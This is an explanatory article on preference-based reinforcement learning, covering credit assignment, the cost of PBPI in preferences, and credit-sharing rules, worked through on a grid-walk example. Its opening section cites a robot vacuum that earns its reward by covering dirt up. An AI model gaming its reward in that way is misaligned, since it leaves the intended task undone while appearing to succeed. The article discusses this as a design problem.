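# Credit assignment and convergence speed in preference-based reinforcement learning

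## What does an agent learn from when it has only preferences?

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from judgements about which of two attempts at a task is better. The judge is usually a person. The agent never sees the rewards used in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward.

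Researchers turned from numerical rewards to preferences because good rewards are hard to write down. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera finds no dirt, so it can earn the reward by covering the dirt up. Another of its examples is cancer treatment, where a patient's death ought to carry an infinite penalty. The usual algorithms can't handle infinite numbers, so the designer has to choose a finite penalty, which puts a finite value on a life. People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score either. But a comparison carries much less information than a score and takes up somebody's time, so the agent needs to learn as much as it can from each one.

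### A walk across a grid

Suppose, for example, that an agent moves on a grid of 25 squares, with columns lettered A to E from left to right and rows numbered 1 to 5 from bottom to top. It starts in A1 and has to reach E5. The state is the square it stands on, and the actions are the moves up, down, left and right. A state and an action taken in it form a state-action pair. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. A trajectory is the sequence of squares and moves in one complete walk.

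Suppose that each move costs one point, and that C3 holds a puddle which costs four points more to enter. The sum of the rewards over a trajectory is its return. (For tasks that can go on for ever, the usual definition multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies below 1, to keep the sum finite. The grid can do without.) Three walks will serve as examples:

| Walk | Squares in order | Points up to C2 | Points from C2 on | Return |
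|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A1 B1 C1 C2 D2 D3 D4 E4 E5 | −3 | −5 | −8 |
| Detour | A1 A2 A1 B1 C1 C2 D2 D3 D4 E4 E5 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Puddle | A1 B1 C1 C2 C3 C4 D4 E4 E5 | −3 | −9 | −12 |

The return can be computed only after a walk ends, so the agent needs a forecast to choose a move. The usual forecast is the Q-value, the expected return after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. Suppose the policy goes right from A1 to C1 and up to C2, chooses right or up there with equal probability, and then finishes as in the table; from A2 it steps back down to A1. At C2, moving right has a Q-value of −5 and moving up has one of −9. At A1, moving right has a Q-value of −10 (−3 for reaching C2 and −7 on average for the rest), while moving up has one of −12 because the agent first makes two extra moves, to A2 and back.

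A rollout is a trajectory that the agent produces by taking a chosen first action and then following its current policy. From A1, the detour walk is a possible rollout for moving up, and the puddle walk is a possible rollout for moving right.

### Taking the rewards away

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor and a reward function. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. Abbeel and Ng dropped the reward function in 2004. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz from 2013, adopted this reward-free process as the common framework for the field.

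The later survey by Wirth and colleagues replaces the reward with a preference function ρ. For any two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) is the probability that the judge prefers the first. It is a probability because judges make mistakes. The agent sees a list of verdicts but not ρ itself, and its goal is a policy that agrees with the verdicts as well as possible. The survey defines a policy as satisfying a verdict if it makes the preferred trajectory more probable than the other. It notes that this requirement is weak, because the difference in probability may be tiny, and that a fallible judge's verdicts can contradict one another.

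In experiments, a program often replaces the judge. In Wirth's dissertation, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the program compared the returns of two trajectories under a reward hidden from the learning algorithm. The points on the grid can be used in the same way.

A judge can rank two actions in the same state (an action preference, such as right over up at C2), two states (a state preference, such as D2 over C3), or two whole trajectories (a trajectory preference). Action preferences are easy for the algorithm to use, because it can take the preferred action everywhere, but the judge has to know how each action will turn out in the long run. At A1, for instance, up and right both lose one point immediately, so a judge who looked only one move ahead would have no reason to choose between them. With state preferences, the judge doesn't have to compare actions but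 still has to predict what will follow from each state.

To state a preference between two trajectories, the expert only has to look at what happened in each. Wirth and colleagues consider this the least demanding kind of preference for the expert, and most algorithms use it. It is also the most general kind, since a preference between two actions amounts to a preference between two single-step trajectories. The two trajectories should start in the same state, though, or the preference may mostly reflect a lucky start rather than the agent's choices.

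### What a verdict leaves out

Wirth identifies three ways in which trajectory preferences lose information: aggregation, binarization and relativization. Suppose the judge prefers the detour walk to the puddle walk.

Aggregation means that a preference applies to the whole trajectory. The two walks contain eighteen moves in total, but the agent receives only one preference. If it could see the rewards, it would find a five-point penalty on the move into C3 and know that this move was the problem.

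Binarization removes the size of the difference between two trajectories. The detour walk wins by two points, but the agent would receive the same signal if it won by ninety, as it would against a dry walk of a hundred moves. This matters a good deal in one of Wirth's test problems, a 5 × 5 grid whose squares give rewards from 1/256 in one corner to 1 in the opposite corner. A chosen move succeeds half the time, and each trajectory lasts 300 steps. Wirth remarks that the task is simple for an agent that knows the rewards, but that the rewards are similar enough to make exact reconstruction difficult from trajectory preferences alone.

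Relativization means that there is no absolute scale. The agent can compare a return of −10 with any other return, but a verdict holds only for the pair that the judge saw. If the detour and the direct walk have both beaten the puddle walk, the agent cannot rank the two winners without asking again. It also does not know whether either is good, because two bad walks with returns of −110 and −112 would have produced the same verdict as the detour and the puddle walk.

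### From returns to verdicts and back

To work back from verdicts to values, an algorithm needs an assumption about how the judge decides. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) traces the standard one to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017: people tend to prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 makes "tend to" precise. For trajectories with returns R₁ and R₂,

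P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

The detour walk is two points better than the puddle walk, so the judge prefers it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The direct walk is four points better than the puddle walk, which raises the probability to about 0.98. If two walks have equal returns, the probability is 0.5. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) also uses 0.5 as the label when an annotator has no preference, and uses 1 or 0 when the preference is clear.

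The formula depends only on the difference between the returns, so adding 100 points to every walk changes none of the probabilities. This is relativization in algebraic form. The information lost to binarization, however, can be partly recovered. A judge who follows the formula will prefer the detour to the puddle 88 times in a hundred and the direct walk to the puddle 98 times, so an agent could infer from many judgements that the second gap is wider. It could not infer this from a judge who never errs, because that judge would reject the puddle every time in both comparisons.

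Aggregation is harder to solve. If the puddle moved from C3 to C4, all three returns would stay the same, because the puddle walk crosses both squares and the other two cross neither. No number of comparisons among these walks could locate the puddle. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that comparisons constrain the order of trajectory clips but do not determine the reward of each step. A per-step reward model, a learned function that scores single steps, can therefore fit the verdicts equally well with many different assignments of reward.

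### Which move deserves the credit?

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of finding which actions were responsible for an outcome. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and warns that crediting the wrong actions can mislead the agent and slow its learning. The problem also arises without preferences. In the chess example in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the agent receives +1, −1 or 0 only at the end of the game, although a win rarely results from the last move alone. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that delayed feedback also makes it hard to tell luck from good judgement.

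An agent that receives a reward for every step can split a trajectory anywhere and add up the rewards in either part. It cannot do this with a preference between two complete trajectories. Wirth and Fürnkranz explain that such a preference is not valid for subsequences, because nobody knows how the missing state-action pairs influenced it. For example, the detour walk is better than the puddle walk overall, but it is worse up to C2 (−5 against −3) and better only after C2 (−5 against −9). An agent that applied the overall preference to every part would correctly conclude that right is better than up at C2, but wrongly conclude that up is better than right at A1.

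An agent that credits only the first move, as the 2012 algorithm PBPI does, would draw exactly the wrong conclusion. Under the coin-tossing policy, a rollout that starts with up returns −10 or −14 and one that starts with right returns −8 or −12, so up, the worse first move, wins one comparison in four even if the judge never makes a mistake.

Credit assignment is easier when the judge compares short segments instead of full trajectories. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges this but uses full trajectories in its simulations, because earlier findings showed that people's choices between segments were better predicted by how far the behaviour fell short of the best available than by the sum of the rewards. Several theoretical analyses listed in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) avoid the problem by assuming preferences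 between state-action pairs.

### Learning from samples

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to estimate Q-values from experience. Monte Carlo estimation does this by averaging the returns of many sampled trajectories. Authors use the names of its two versions, first-visit and every-visit, in different ways. Kang gives the standard definitions in lecture slides that draw on Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). First-visit estimation averages the returns that follow the first visit to a state in each episode, and every-visit estimation averages those that follow all visits. The detour walk passes through A1 twice, with a return of −10 after the first visit and −8 after the second, so the first-visit method records only −10 while the every-visit method records both.

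In Wirth's usage, which the names of the preference algorithms follow, a first-visit method updates only the first state-action pair of each rollout, while an every-visit method updates the later pairs too. The detour walk therefore gives the first-visit method one estimate (−10 for moving up from A1) and the every-visit method ten, including −5 for moving right at C2. The nine extra estimates require no further walking, because the agent can compute each one by summing the rewards from that step onward (the reward-to-go). With only preferences, the agent has no rewards to sum, so an every-visit method needs another way to evaluate the later parts of the walk.

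The agent also improves its estimates only for actions it tries. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces slot machines with unknown payouts, and using pulls to learn about other machines leaves fewer for the one that looks best so far. In the dueling version, the gambler picks two machines and learns only which one won. Wirth and colleagues point out that each state defines a bandit with the actions as its arms, but the agent has to optimise over sequences of bandits.

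An action's value depends on what the policy does later. Once the policy always goes right at C2 instead of tossing a coin, the value of moving right from A1 rises from −10 to −8, although nothing about A1 has changed. An agent that had stopped trying an arm too early would miss such a change, which is one reason to use a rule like EXP3, which never stops exploring. In PbRL, the agent has to explore both how the environment responds to its actions and what the judge prefers.

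### What counts as fast

The claim that one method learns faster than another may mean that it needs fewer preferences, fewer trajectories or fewer policy updates. Preferences take human time. Trajectories take time on a simulator or a robot, but Wirth notes that generating them can be less demanding than collecting preferences and mostly autonomous. Many algorithms ignore this difference. Policy updates take computation, and if the agent waits for new preferences before each one, the number of updates also determines how many times a person has to be available to give them.

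An agent that uses fewer trajectories may need more preferences, and vice versa. If a judge compares every pair among n trajectories, the agent gets n(n − 1)/2 preferences, so ten trajectories yield 45 preferences in a single round, followed by one policy update. An agent that generates two trajectories per round gets one preference each time, so it needs 90 trajectories to collect 45 preferences, and it updates its policy 45 times along the way. Both procedures use the same number of preferences, but the second uses nine times as many trajectories. It may still learn more, because its later comparisons are between trajectories from a better policy.

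*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) treats the number of preference queries separately from regret, the total value lost during learning compared with always acting optimally. Its improved algorithm collects trajectory pairs in batches and selects the most informative comparisons, which several people can then answer at the same time. Batching shortens the wait for answers even when the number of questions stays the same.

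## Why is learning slow when a preference updates one state-action pair?

Preference-based approximate policy iteration (PBPI) compares two rollouts and learns only about their first actions. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Preference-based reinforcement learning: a formal framework and a policy iteration algorithm*, building on a method that Lagoudakis and Parr published in 2003. In that earlier method, the agent uses rollouts to estimate the Q-value of every action in a sample of states, then trains a classifier to predict the best action in any state. PBPI keeps the rollouts but learns to rank all the actions.

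### One round of PBPI

The agent begins with a random policy and repeats the following steps:

1. Sample k states.
2. In each sampled state, take every available action n times, and follow the current policy after that first action.
3. For every pair of actions, compare the rollouts that began with one action with the rollouts that began with the other.
4. If one action comes out clearly ahead, record that it is better than the other in that state. Record nothing about the states that the rollouts passed through later.
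5. Train a label ranker on these records. The new policy takes the top-ranked action in each state.
6. Discard the records and start again, until the policy stops improving or the agent reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

A label ranker is a learned function that takes a description of a state and ranks the available actions. To build one, PBPI trains a separate model for each pair of actions. Each model outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is one action's share of a single vote, and the other action gets the rest. Suppose a cart can push left, push right or stay idle, and the models give right 0.9 against left, right 0.6 against idle, and idle 0.7 against left. Right then gets 1.5 votes, idle 1.1 and left 0.4, so the policy pushes right.

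If the agent sees rewards, it can decide which action is "clearly ahead" by comparing the average returns with a statistical test. If it has only preferences, it can count wins and apply a sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would produce a score at least that lopsided. With ten comparisons and a 10 per cent threshold, an action needs at least eight wins (on a one-sided test with no ties). Ten judgements therefore produce at most one record.

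### Pendulums and cars

In their first case study, Fürnkranz and colleagues used two standard control tasks to test whether learning from every pair of actions is better than learning only from the best action. In the inverted pendulum task, a cart has to keep a pole upright for more than 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. In the mountain car task, a car that is too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to get out in fewer than 75 steps by rocking back and forth. The agents received numerical rewards in both tasks because the older classifier method can't work without them. The experiment therefore measures the value of pairwise records but doesn't test PBPI with a judge.

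The team compared three methods that used the same kind of rollouts. API, the classifier method, learned from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. PAPI used a label ranker but trained it only on comparisons between that best action and the rest. PBPI used every pair of actions that differed significantly. The team tried 75 combinations of settings, with 10 to 200 sampled states and a limit of 10 to 200 rollouts per action, and ran each combination ten times. They also divided the range of possible forces into 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions.

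The more actions there were, the further PBPI pulled ahead. Its highest success rate stayed about the same, while those of API and PAPI fell. The reason is that a single winner becomes rare when many actions are nearly alike:

| Task | Actions | States used by API and PAPI | States used by PBPI | Possible preferences used by API and PAPI | Possible preferences used by PBPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
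| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% | 16% | 58% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% | 9% | 31% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

PBPI used its rollouts much more efficiently than the other two methods, but it still could not separate the two actions in 72 per cent of the possible pairs in the nine-action mountain car. Comparing those pairs took little extra computation because a program was comparing returns it had already computed. A person would have had to judge those pairs too, and the agent would have learned nothing from the answers.

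### Choosing a dose

The second case study had no reward function. Fürnkranz and colleagues took a simulation of chemotherapy from Zhao and colleagues (2009), who had needed four thresholds and eight scores to turn a patient's condition into rewards, including −60 for death. The state consists of the tumour size Y and the toxicity X, a measure of how unwell the treatment has made the patient. Each month the agent chooses a dose D of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0, and the state changes by

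ΔY = 0.15 · max(X, X₀) − 1.2 · (D − 0.5), as long as Y > 0,

ΔX = 0.1 · max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 · (D − 0.5),

where X₀ and Y₀ are the starting values. A patient who starts with a tumour of size 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5 and receives a dose of 0.7 has a tumour of 1.335 and a toxicity of 0.89 a month later. The risk of death rises with both.

A simple rule generated the preferences. It ranked a treatment that the patient survived above one that the patient did not. If the patient survived both, it ranked higher the treatment that was no worse in either peak toxicity over six months or final tumour size. If each treatment was better on one measure, or if the patient died under both, the rule gave no preference. For every pair of doses in a state, the agent made ten comparisons and applied the sign test.

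PBPI learned its policy from 1,000 simulated patients and was tested on 200 new ones. The learned policy had a significantly better average rank for death rates than the four constant doses and a policy that chose doses at random. No random mixture of the constant doses could beat it on both toxicity and tumour size.

PBPI can learn without numerical rewards, even when some trajectories are incomparable, but it needs many comparisons. Four doses make six pairs, and at ten comparisons per pair, each state took 60. Even if the agent evaluated only one state for each of the 1,000 patients, a single round would take 60,000 comparisons.

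### Counting the preferences

With |A| actions there are |A|(|A| − 1)/2 pairs in each state. If the judge compares the first rollout of one action with the first rollout of the other, the second with the second, and so on, each pair takes n preferences. One round therefore takes

k · n · |A|(|A| − 1)/2

preferences. Ten states, ten rollouts per action and three actions make 10 · 10 · 3 = 300. These were the smallest settings in the pendulum and mountain car experiments. With the same k and n, the other action sets would cost a judge far more:

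| Actions | Pairs per state | Rollouts per round | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 10 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 36 | 900 | 3,600 |
| 17 | 136 | 1,700 | 13,600 |

Suppose a task has 100 states and three actions, which form three pairs, and the agent collects ten comparisons for every pair in every state. Each round of evaluation then needs 100 · 3 · 10 = 3,000 preferences and yields one policy improvement. At half a minute per preference, a person would spend 25 hours on each round.

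Fürnkranz and colleagues also tried comparing only two randomly chosen actions in each state, which let the agent visit more states. In the pendulum task with five actions, this made no clear difference to the success rate for a given number of training preferences, but it needed more simulated actions. This is because ten rollouts give up to 20 preferences when they cover all five actions in two states, but only up to five when they cover two actions in five states.

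### Where the effort goes

According to Wirth and Fürnkranz, PBPI needs so many evaluations because each preference updates only one pair of actions in one state. A pendulum rollout could last 1,500 steps, so a judge comparing two rollouts would see up to 3,000 actions, but the agent would use the preference to update only one state.

The later actions also make the comparison of the first ones less reliable. On the grid, moving right from A1 wins only three comparisons in four against moving up, because of the coin toss at C2. With ten comparisons, right reaches the required eight wins about 53 per cent of the time, and in nearly all other cases the agent records nothing. Yet many of those pairs of walks take different directions at C2, and the agent could have learned from them to avoid the puddle. PBPI treats the choice at C2 as noise. *EPMC* (2013), short for every-visit preference Monte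 Carlo, instead uses preferences between whole trajectories to estimate the relative Q-values of actions taken along the way.

PBPI also runs the same number of rollouts for every action, however badly the action has done so far. Only |A| − 1 of the pairs in a state include the best action. With three actions that is two pairs out of three, but with 17 it is 16 out of 136, or about 12 per cent. The pendulum and mountain car results show that comparisons among the other actions can be useful, but in those experiments the rollouts produced them without extra work. When a person has to make each comparison, dropping an action that keeps losing can save time, and bandit rules allow this. One advantage of equal sampling, as Wirth and colleagues point out, is that an algorithm that samples exhaustively needs no separate method of exploration.

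PBPI also throws away data. At 300 preferences a round, ten rounds use 3,000, but the final policy comes from a ranker trained only on the last 300. The earlier preferences affect the final policy only by shaping the policy that produced the later rollouts.

Keeping all the data is not safe either, because a comparison can go out of date. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz et al., 2011), the first version of the method, defines a preference between two actions relative to the policy that the agent follows afterwards. Suppose the policy on the grid always walks from C2 into the puddle and wastes two moves whenever it goes through D1. From C1, moving up to C2 then returns −10 and moving right to D1 returns −8, so the agent records that right is better. If the next policy avoids the puddle, moving up returns −6 and the record is wrong, although the judge made no mistake.

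One of these problems can occur without the other. For example, a comparison made at D4 is still valid after the change at C2, because the agent does not go back to C2 from D4, but PBPI discards it anyway. A better algorithm might keep such comparisons, or give old ones less weight, but no way of storing data can make the comparison at C1 correct again.

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) describes an algorithm that avoids the problem by working backwards. It finds the best action in every state at the last step of the task, then at the step before, and so on to the start. Each rollout follows the policy already chosen for the later steps, which does not change afterwards. On the grid, an agent that had first found the best action at C2 would find that right beats up at A1 every time (−8 against −10). The drawback is that small errors add up over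 the steps, so the algorithm allows each state only a share of the total error, and that share shrinks as the task gets longer.

### Starting from any state

If a preference teaches the agent only about the state where the rollouts began, the agent has to start rollouts many times in every state it needs to learn about. With three actions and ten rollouts per action, it needs 30 starts from the same state.

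Restarting repeatedly from a chosen state is easy in a simulator. In the mountain car task, the program drew a position and a speed at random and put the car there. For the pendulum, it applied up to 100 random actions to an upright pole and used the resulting state. A real robot is harder to reset, especially if the state includes its speed. A doctor cannot return a patient's tumour to its original size in order to try each of four doses ten times. Fürnkranz and colleagues called such a simulator a strong prerequisite and planned to develop a version of their method that learns as the agent acts.

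What they lacked was an equivalent of the Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to the value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · V(s′).

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state (assuming for simplicity that the action always leads to the same one), and V(s′) is the expected return from there. If an agent that receives rewards has learned that C2 is worth −5, it can calculate that moving up from C1 is worth −1 − 5 = −6 without another rollout. An agent that has learned only that right is better than up at C2 has no number to pass back to C1, so it has to make new rollouts from C1 and query the judge again.

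If an agent can restart from any state, the choice of starting states can speed up learning. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) uses recorded data from experts to choose additional starting states, and reports considerably faster learning. That work does not involve preferences, but choosing useful starting states should matter at least as much to PBPI, which learns directly only about the states it starts from.

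### What the restriction buys

PBPI uses each preference to compare only the first actions of two rollouts, so it doesn't need to identify which later choice decided the outcome. Each rollout shows what may happen after one action under the current policy. A single comparison can mislead, but over many comparisons the share of wins approaches the true probability that one action leads to a better trajectory than the other. On the grid, the action "up" would get the eight wins it needs in only about four of every 10,000 sets of ten comparisons from A1. PBPI therefore hardly ever reaches the wrong conclusion there, although it often fails to reach any conclusion.

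Methods that assign credit to later choices don't have this protection. Wirth and colleagues note that these methods may converge faster and with fewer preferences, but that their estimates are heuristic and may be incorrect. More data may not remove an error caused by the rule for assigning credit.

The restriction also means that the judge doesn't have to predict what would follow each action, as action preferences usually require. The current policy generates the rest of each trajectory, so the judge only has to compare the results. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) studies a setting that avoids the credit assignment problem in another way, by giving the agent a preference between two actions in each state. This feedback is local, but someone or something has to provide it at every state.

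PBPI's wins are a limited measure of quality because they ignore the size of each win or loss. An action that wins by one point nine times out of ten and loses by a hundred points the tenth time will easily pass the sign test, although its average return is much worse. Wirth calls this binarization, and extra comparisons do not recover the lost information.

### Ranker or table

The illustration with 3,000 preferences assumed that the agent evaluates every state separately, as it would have to if it stored its estimates in a table with one entry for each state and pair of actions. A new preference changes only one entry. If the agent has never started a rollout in a state, the entries for that state are still blank.

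A label ranker can learn faster because it works with a description of the state, which in the pendulum task is the pole's angle and how fast it is turning. If the agent learns to push right at one angle, the ranker will usually predict the same action at a slightly different angle. This is how PBPI could learn from at most 200 sampled states per round even though angle and speed vary continuously. A table could not list every combination of angle and speed unless someone first divided them into a finite number of boxes.

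The ranker helps more when states with similar descriptions call for similar actions. On the grid, moving up may be sensible at B2 and D2, but at C2 it leads into the puddle. A ranker that is given only the coordinates could wrongly favour moving up at C2 because of what it learned from B2 and D2. Wirth and colleagues describe the same trade-off in PBPI's neural network, which generalises across states but may introduce approximation errors.

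The ranker also does not reduce the work of evaluating a state once the agent has sampled it. Comparing three actions ten times per pair still takes 30 preferences, and the agent still retrains the ranker on fresh data in every round. The ranker needs a model for every pair of actions, so three actions require 3 models and seventeen require 136. Fürnkranz and colleagues advise against this kind of ranker for very large action sets because storing all the models may take too much memory.

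PBPI's ranker can generalise from preferences, but the method that Wirth and Fürnkranz developed next uses a table, so it has to get more out of each preference. They warn that the two algorithms are therefore not directly comparable.

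## How can a preference be traced to the choices that caused it?

Wirth and Fürnkranz get more information from a preference by applying it to several states at once. An agent can compare two actions only if it tried both in the same state, so their method looks for overlapping states, which occur in both trajectories. The detour walk and the puddle walk overlap at A1, B1, C1, C2, D4 and E4. Both walks made the same move at four of these squares. At A1, the detour went up and the puddle walk went right, while at C2, the detour went right and the puddle walk went up. If the judge prefers the detour, one of its choices at A1 and C2 was probably good, but the agent doesn't know which.

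Two rules from 2013 divide the credit for a preference among the choices that led to it. The probabilistic rule, from *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback*, estimates the probability that each choice was the better one. The numeric rule, from *EPMC*, uses the lengths of the two trajectories to estimate how much better it was. With either rule, the agent stores a relative Q-value for each state and pair of actions. Neither rule can compare moves made on different squares, such as D2 and C3, because that would require a measure of how similar two states are.

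### The probabilistic rule

The rule rests on three assumptions:

1. The reason for the preference lies in the overlapping states. This requires the agent to act optimally everywhere else, so that neither trajectory loses anything there.
2. Some overlapping states are decisive, which means that the preferred trajectory took the better action in them. The rule makes no estimate of how much better the action was.
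3. A trajectory that took the better action in d of the K overlapping states wins with probability d/K.

Before the judge decides, the agent has no idea which trajectory chose better in any given state. The rule therefore treats each overlapping state as a fair coin toss, which gives d a binomial distribution:

Pr(d) = C(K, d) / 2^K,

where C(K, d) is the number of ways to choose d states out of K. Each trajectory also has a probability of 1/2 of winning. Bayes' theorem then gives the distribution of d once the agent knows that the trajectory won:

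Pr(d | win) = (d/K) · Pr(d) / (1/2) = (d/K) · C(K, d) / 2^(K−1).

If d of the K states are decisive, any particular one of them is decisive with probability d/K. Multiplying by this and adding up over all values of d gives

Pr(state is decisive | win) = Σ (d/K)² · C(K, d) / 2^(K−1) = (2/K²) · E[d²],

where E[d²] is the average of d² over K fair coin tosses. That average is the variance plus the square of the mean, or K/4 + K²/4 = K(K + 1)/4. The result is

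Pr(state is decisive | win) = (K + 1) / (2K).

The case K = 2 can be checked by hand. Before the comparison, d is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the trajectory wins with probability 0, 1/2 or 1 respectively. A win rules out d = 0 and leaves the other two values equally likely. A given state is decisive half the time if d = 1 and always if d = 2, so after a win it is decisive with probability 0.75.

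### Four pairs of walks

Suppose the agent compares a rollout that starts by going up from A1 with one that starts by going right, and tosses a coin at C2 in each. There are four equally likely pairs. A judge who never makes a mistake would decide them as follows:

| Return after going up | Return after going right | Winner | K | Credit for right over up at A1 | Credit for right over up at C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
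| −10 (right at C2) | −8 (right at C2) | right | 1 | 1 | none |
| −10 (right at C2) | −12 (up at C2) | up | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −14 (up at C2) | −8 (right at C2) | right | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −14 (up at C2) | −12 (up at C2) | right | 1 | 1 | none |

In the second row, which compares the detour with the puddle, the agent mistakenly gives going up at A1 a credit of 0.75 and going right the remaining 0.25. Over all four pairs, however, going right averages 0.75 at A1, and it also averages 0.75 at C2 over the two pairs that differ there. Both averages favour the better action, whereas PBPI would have learned nothing about C2.

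The table counts only the squares where the walks made different moves, because a square where both made the same move can't explain why one of them won. The formal definition of K includes every overlapping state, so it would count all six squares that the detour shares with the puddle walk and lower the credit from 0.75 to 7/12, or about 0.58. EPMC avoids much of this dilution by favouring untried actions when a rollout reaches a state that an earlier one visited.

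### Reach against strength

The more states a preference reaches, the less the agent learns about each one. A probability of 1/2 means that the agent has learned nothing, so the useful part of the credit is the excess over 1/2:

(K + 1)/(2K) − 1/2 = 1/(2K).

Multiplying by K states gives a total of 1/2, however many states there are.

| Overlapping states | Probability that each is decisive | Excess per state | Total excess |
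|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The total stays the same because the third assumption is equivalent to a judge who picks one overlapping state at random, compares only the two actions taken there, and prefers the trajectory with the better one. A trajectory that chose better in d of K states would win with probability d/K, as the rule requires. The preferred trajectory is certain to have taken the better action in the state the judge picked, and has a 1/2 chance of having done so in each of the others, but the agent doesn't know which state was picked. Any given state was picked with probability 1/K, so the chance that the preferred trajectory took the better action there is 1/K + (1 − 1/K)/2, which again equals (K + 1)/(2K).

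Under the same assumptions, the better of two actions is on the winning side in (K + 1)/(2K) of comparisons. After N comparisons, the observed share has a standard error of about 1/(2√N). For the share's excess over one half, 1/(2K), to be twice the standard error, the agent needs N = 4K² comparisons, which is 16 if K is 2 and 400 if K is 10. The 400 comparisons cover all ten states, or an average of 40 per state. An agent that credited only the first action would need the same 400 to learn about a single state. Spreading credit over more states therefore reduces the number of preferences needed, although ten overlapping states don't make a single preference ten times as informative.

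EPMC also combines successive preferences in a way that keeps the numbers small. After each round it moves the stored value part of the way towards the new estimate:

new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · estimate,

where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. This keeps some of the earlier data, which PBPI discards, and lets its influence fade. But it averages the probabilities instead of accumulating the evidence. If an action wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with K = 10, each win contributes 0.55 and each loss 0.45, so the stored value settles near 0.505. A full Bayesian calculation would multiply the odds by 11/9 for each win and by 9/11 for each loss. After 220 wins and 180 losses, the odds that the action is better would be about 3,000 to 1. Either way the agent prefers the right action, but 0.505 is not its probability of being better.

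### Do judges behave like this?

If a trajectory wins with probability d/K, the judge is very erratic. Suppose there are nine overlapping states, and in each the better action is worth one point more than the other. A trajectory that chose better in six states and worse in three is ahead by three points, and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula prefers it 95 per cent of the time. Under the d/K rule, it wins only 67 per cent.

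| Better choices out of nine | Chance of winning under the probabilistic rule | Under Bradley–Terry | Under a majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 1 |

The agent can learn more about each choice from a more reliable judge. Under a majority rule, the trajectory with more good choices always wins. A single choice decides the outcome only if the other eight split four against four, which happens with probability 70/256. The choice agrees with the outcome in all of those cases and in half of the rest, so it agrees with probability 1/2 + 70/512, or about 0.64. This probability is 0.62 for the Bradley–Terry judge and 0.56 for the probabilistic rule.

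The gap widens as the overlap grows. With 101 states, a choice agrees with the verdict with probability 0.54 under the majority rule and 0.505 under the probabilistic rule. Summed over all the states, the excess over 1/2 is about 4 under the majority rule instead of 1/2, because the majority rule's total grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. The probabilistic rule would therefore give too little credit if judges weighed all the choices equally.

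On the grid, the choice at C2 matters more than the choice at A1, because going up loses four points at C2 and only two at A1. If the agent knew these amounts but not which action was better at each square, it could conclude from the detour's win that the detour chose better at C2, but it would learn nothing about A1. The correct probabilities that the detour chose better would be 1 at C2 and 0.5 at A1, whereas the rule gives 0.75 for both. The total excess over 0.5 happens to be right, but the rule assigns half of it to A1 when all of it belongs to C2.

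*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) cites some psychological evidence that people evaluating behaviour attend only to the state-action pairs they need. They presumably don't choose those pairs at random. Someone watching a walk through a puddle, for example, would look at the splash. The paper's method therefore gives more weight to the states that best predict what happens later.

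Equal credit is hard to avoid even with more complicated methods. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a standard learned reward model gave almost flat rewards within each segment on a simulated box-closing task. The model only has to score the preferred segment slightly higher than the other to fit the judge's choice.

### What the agent already knows

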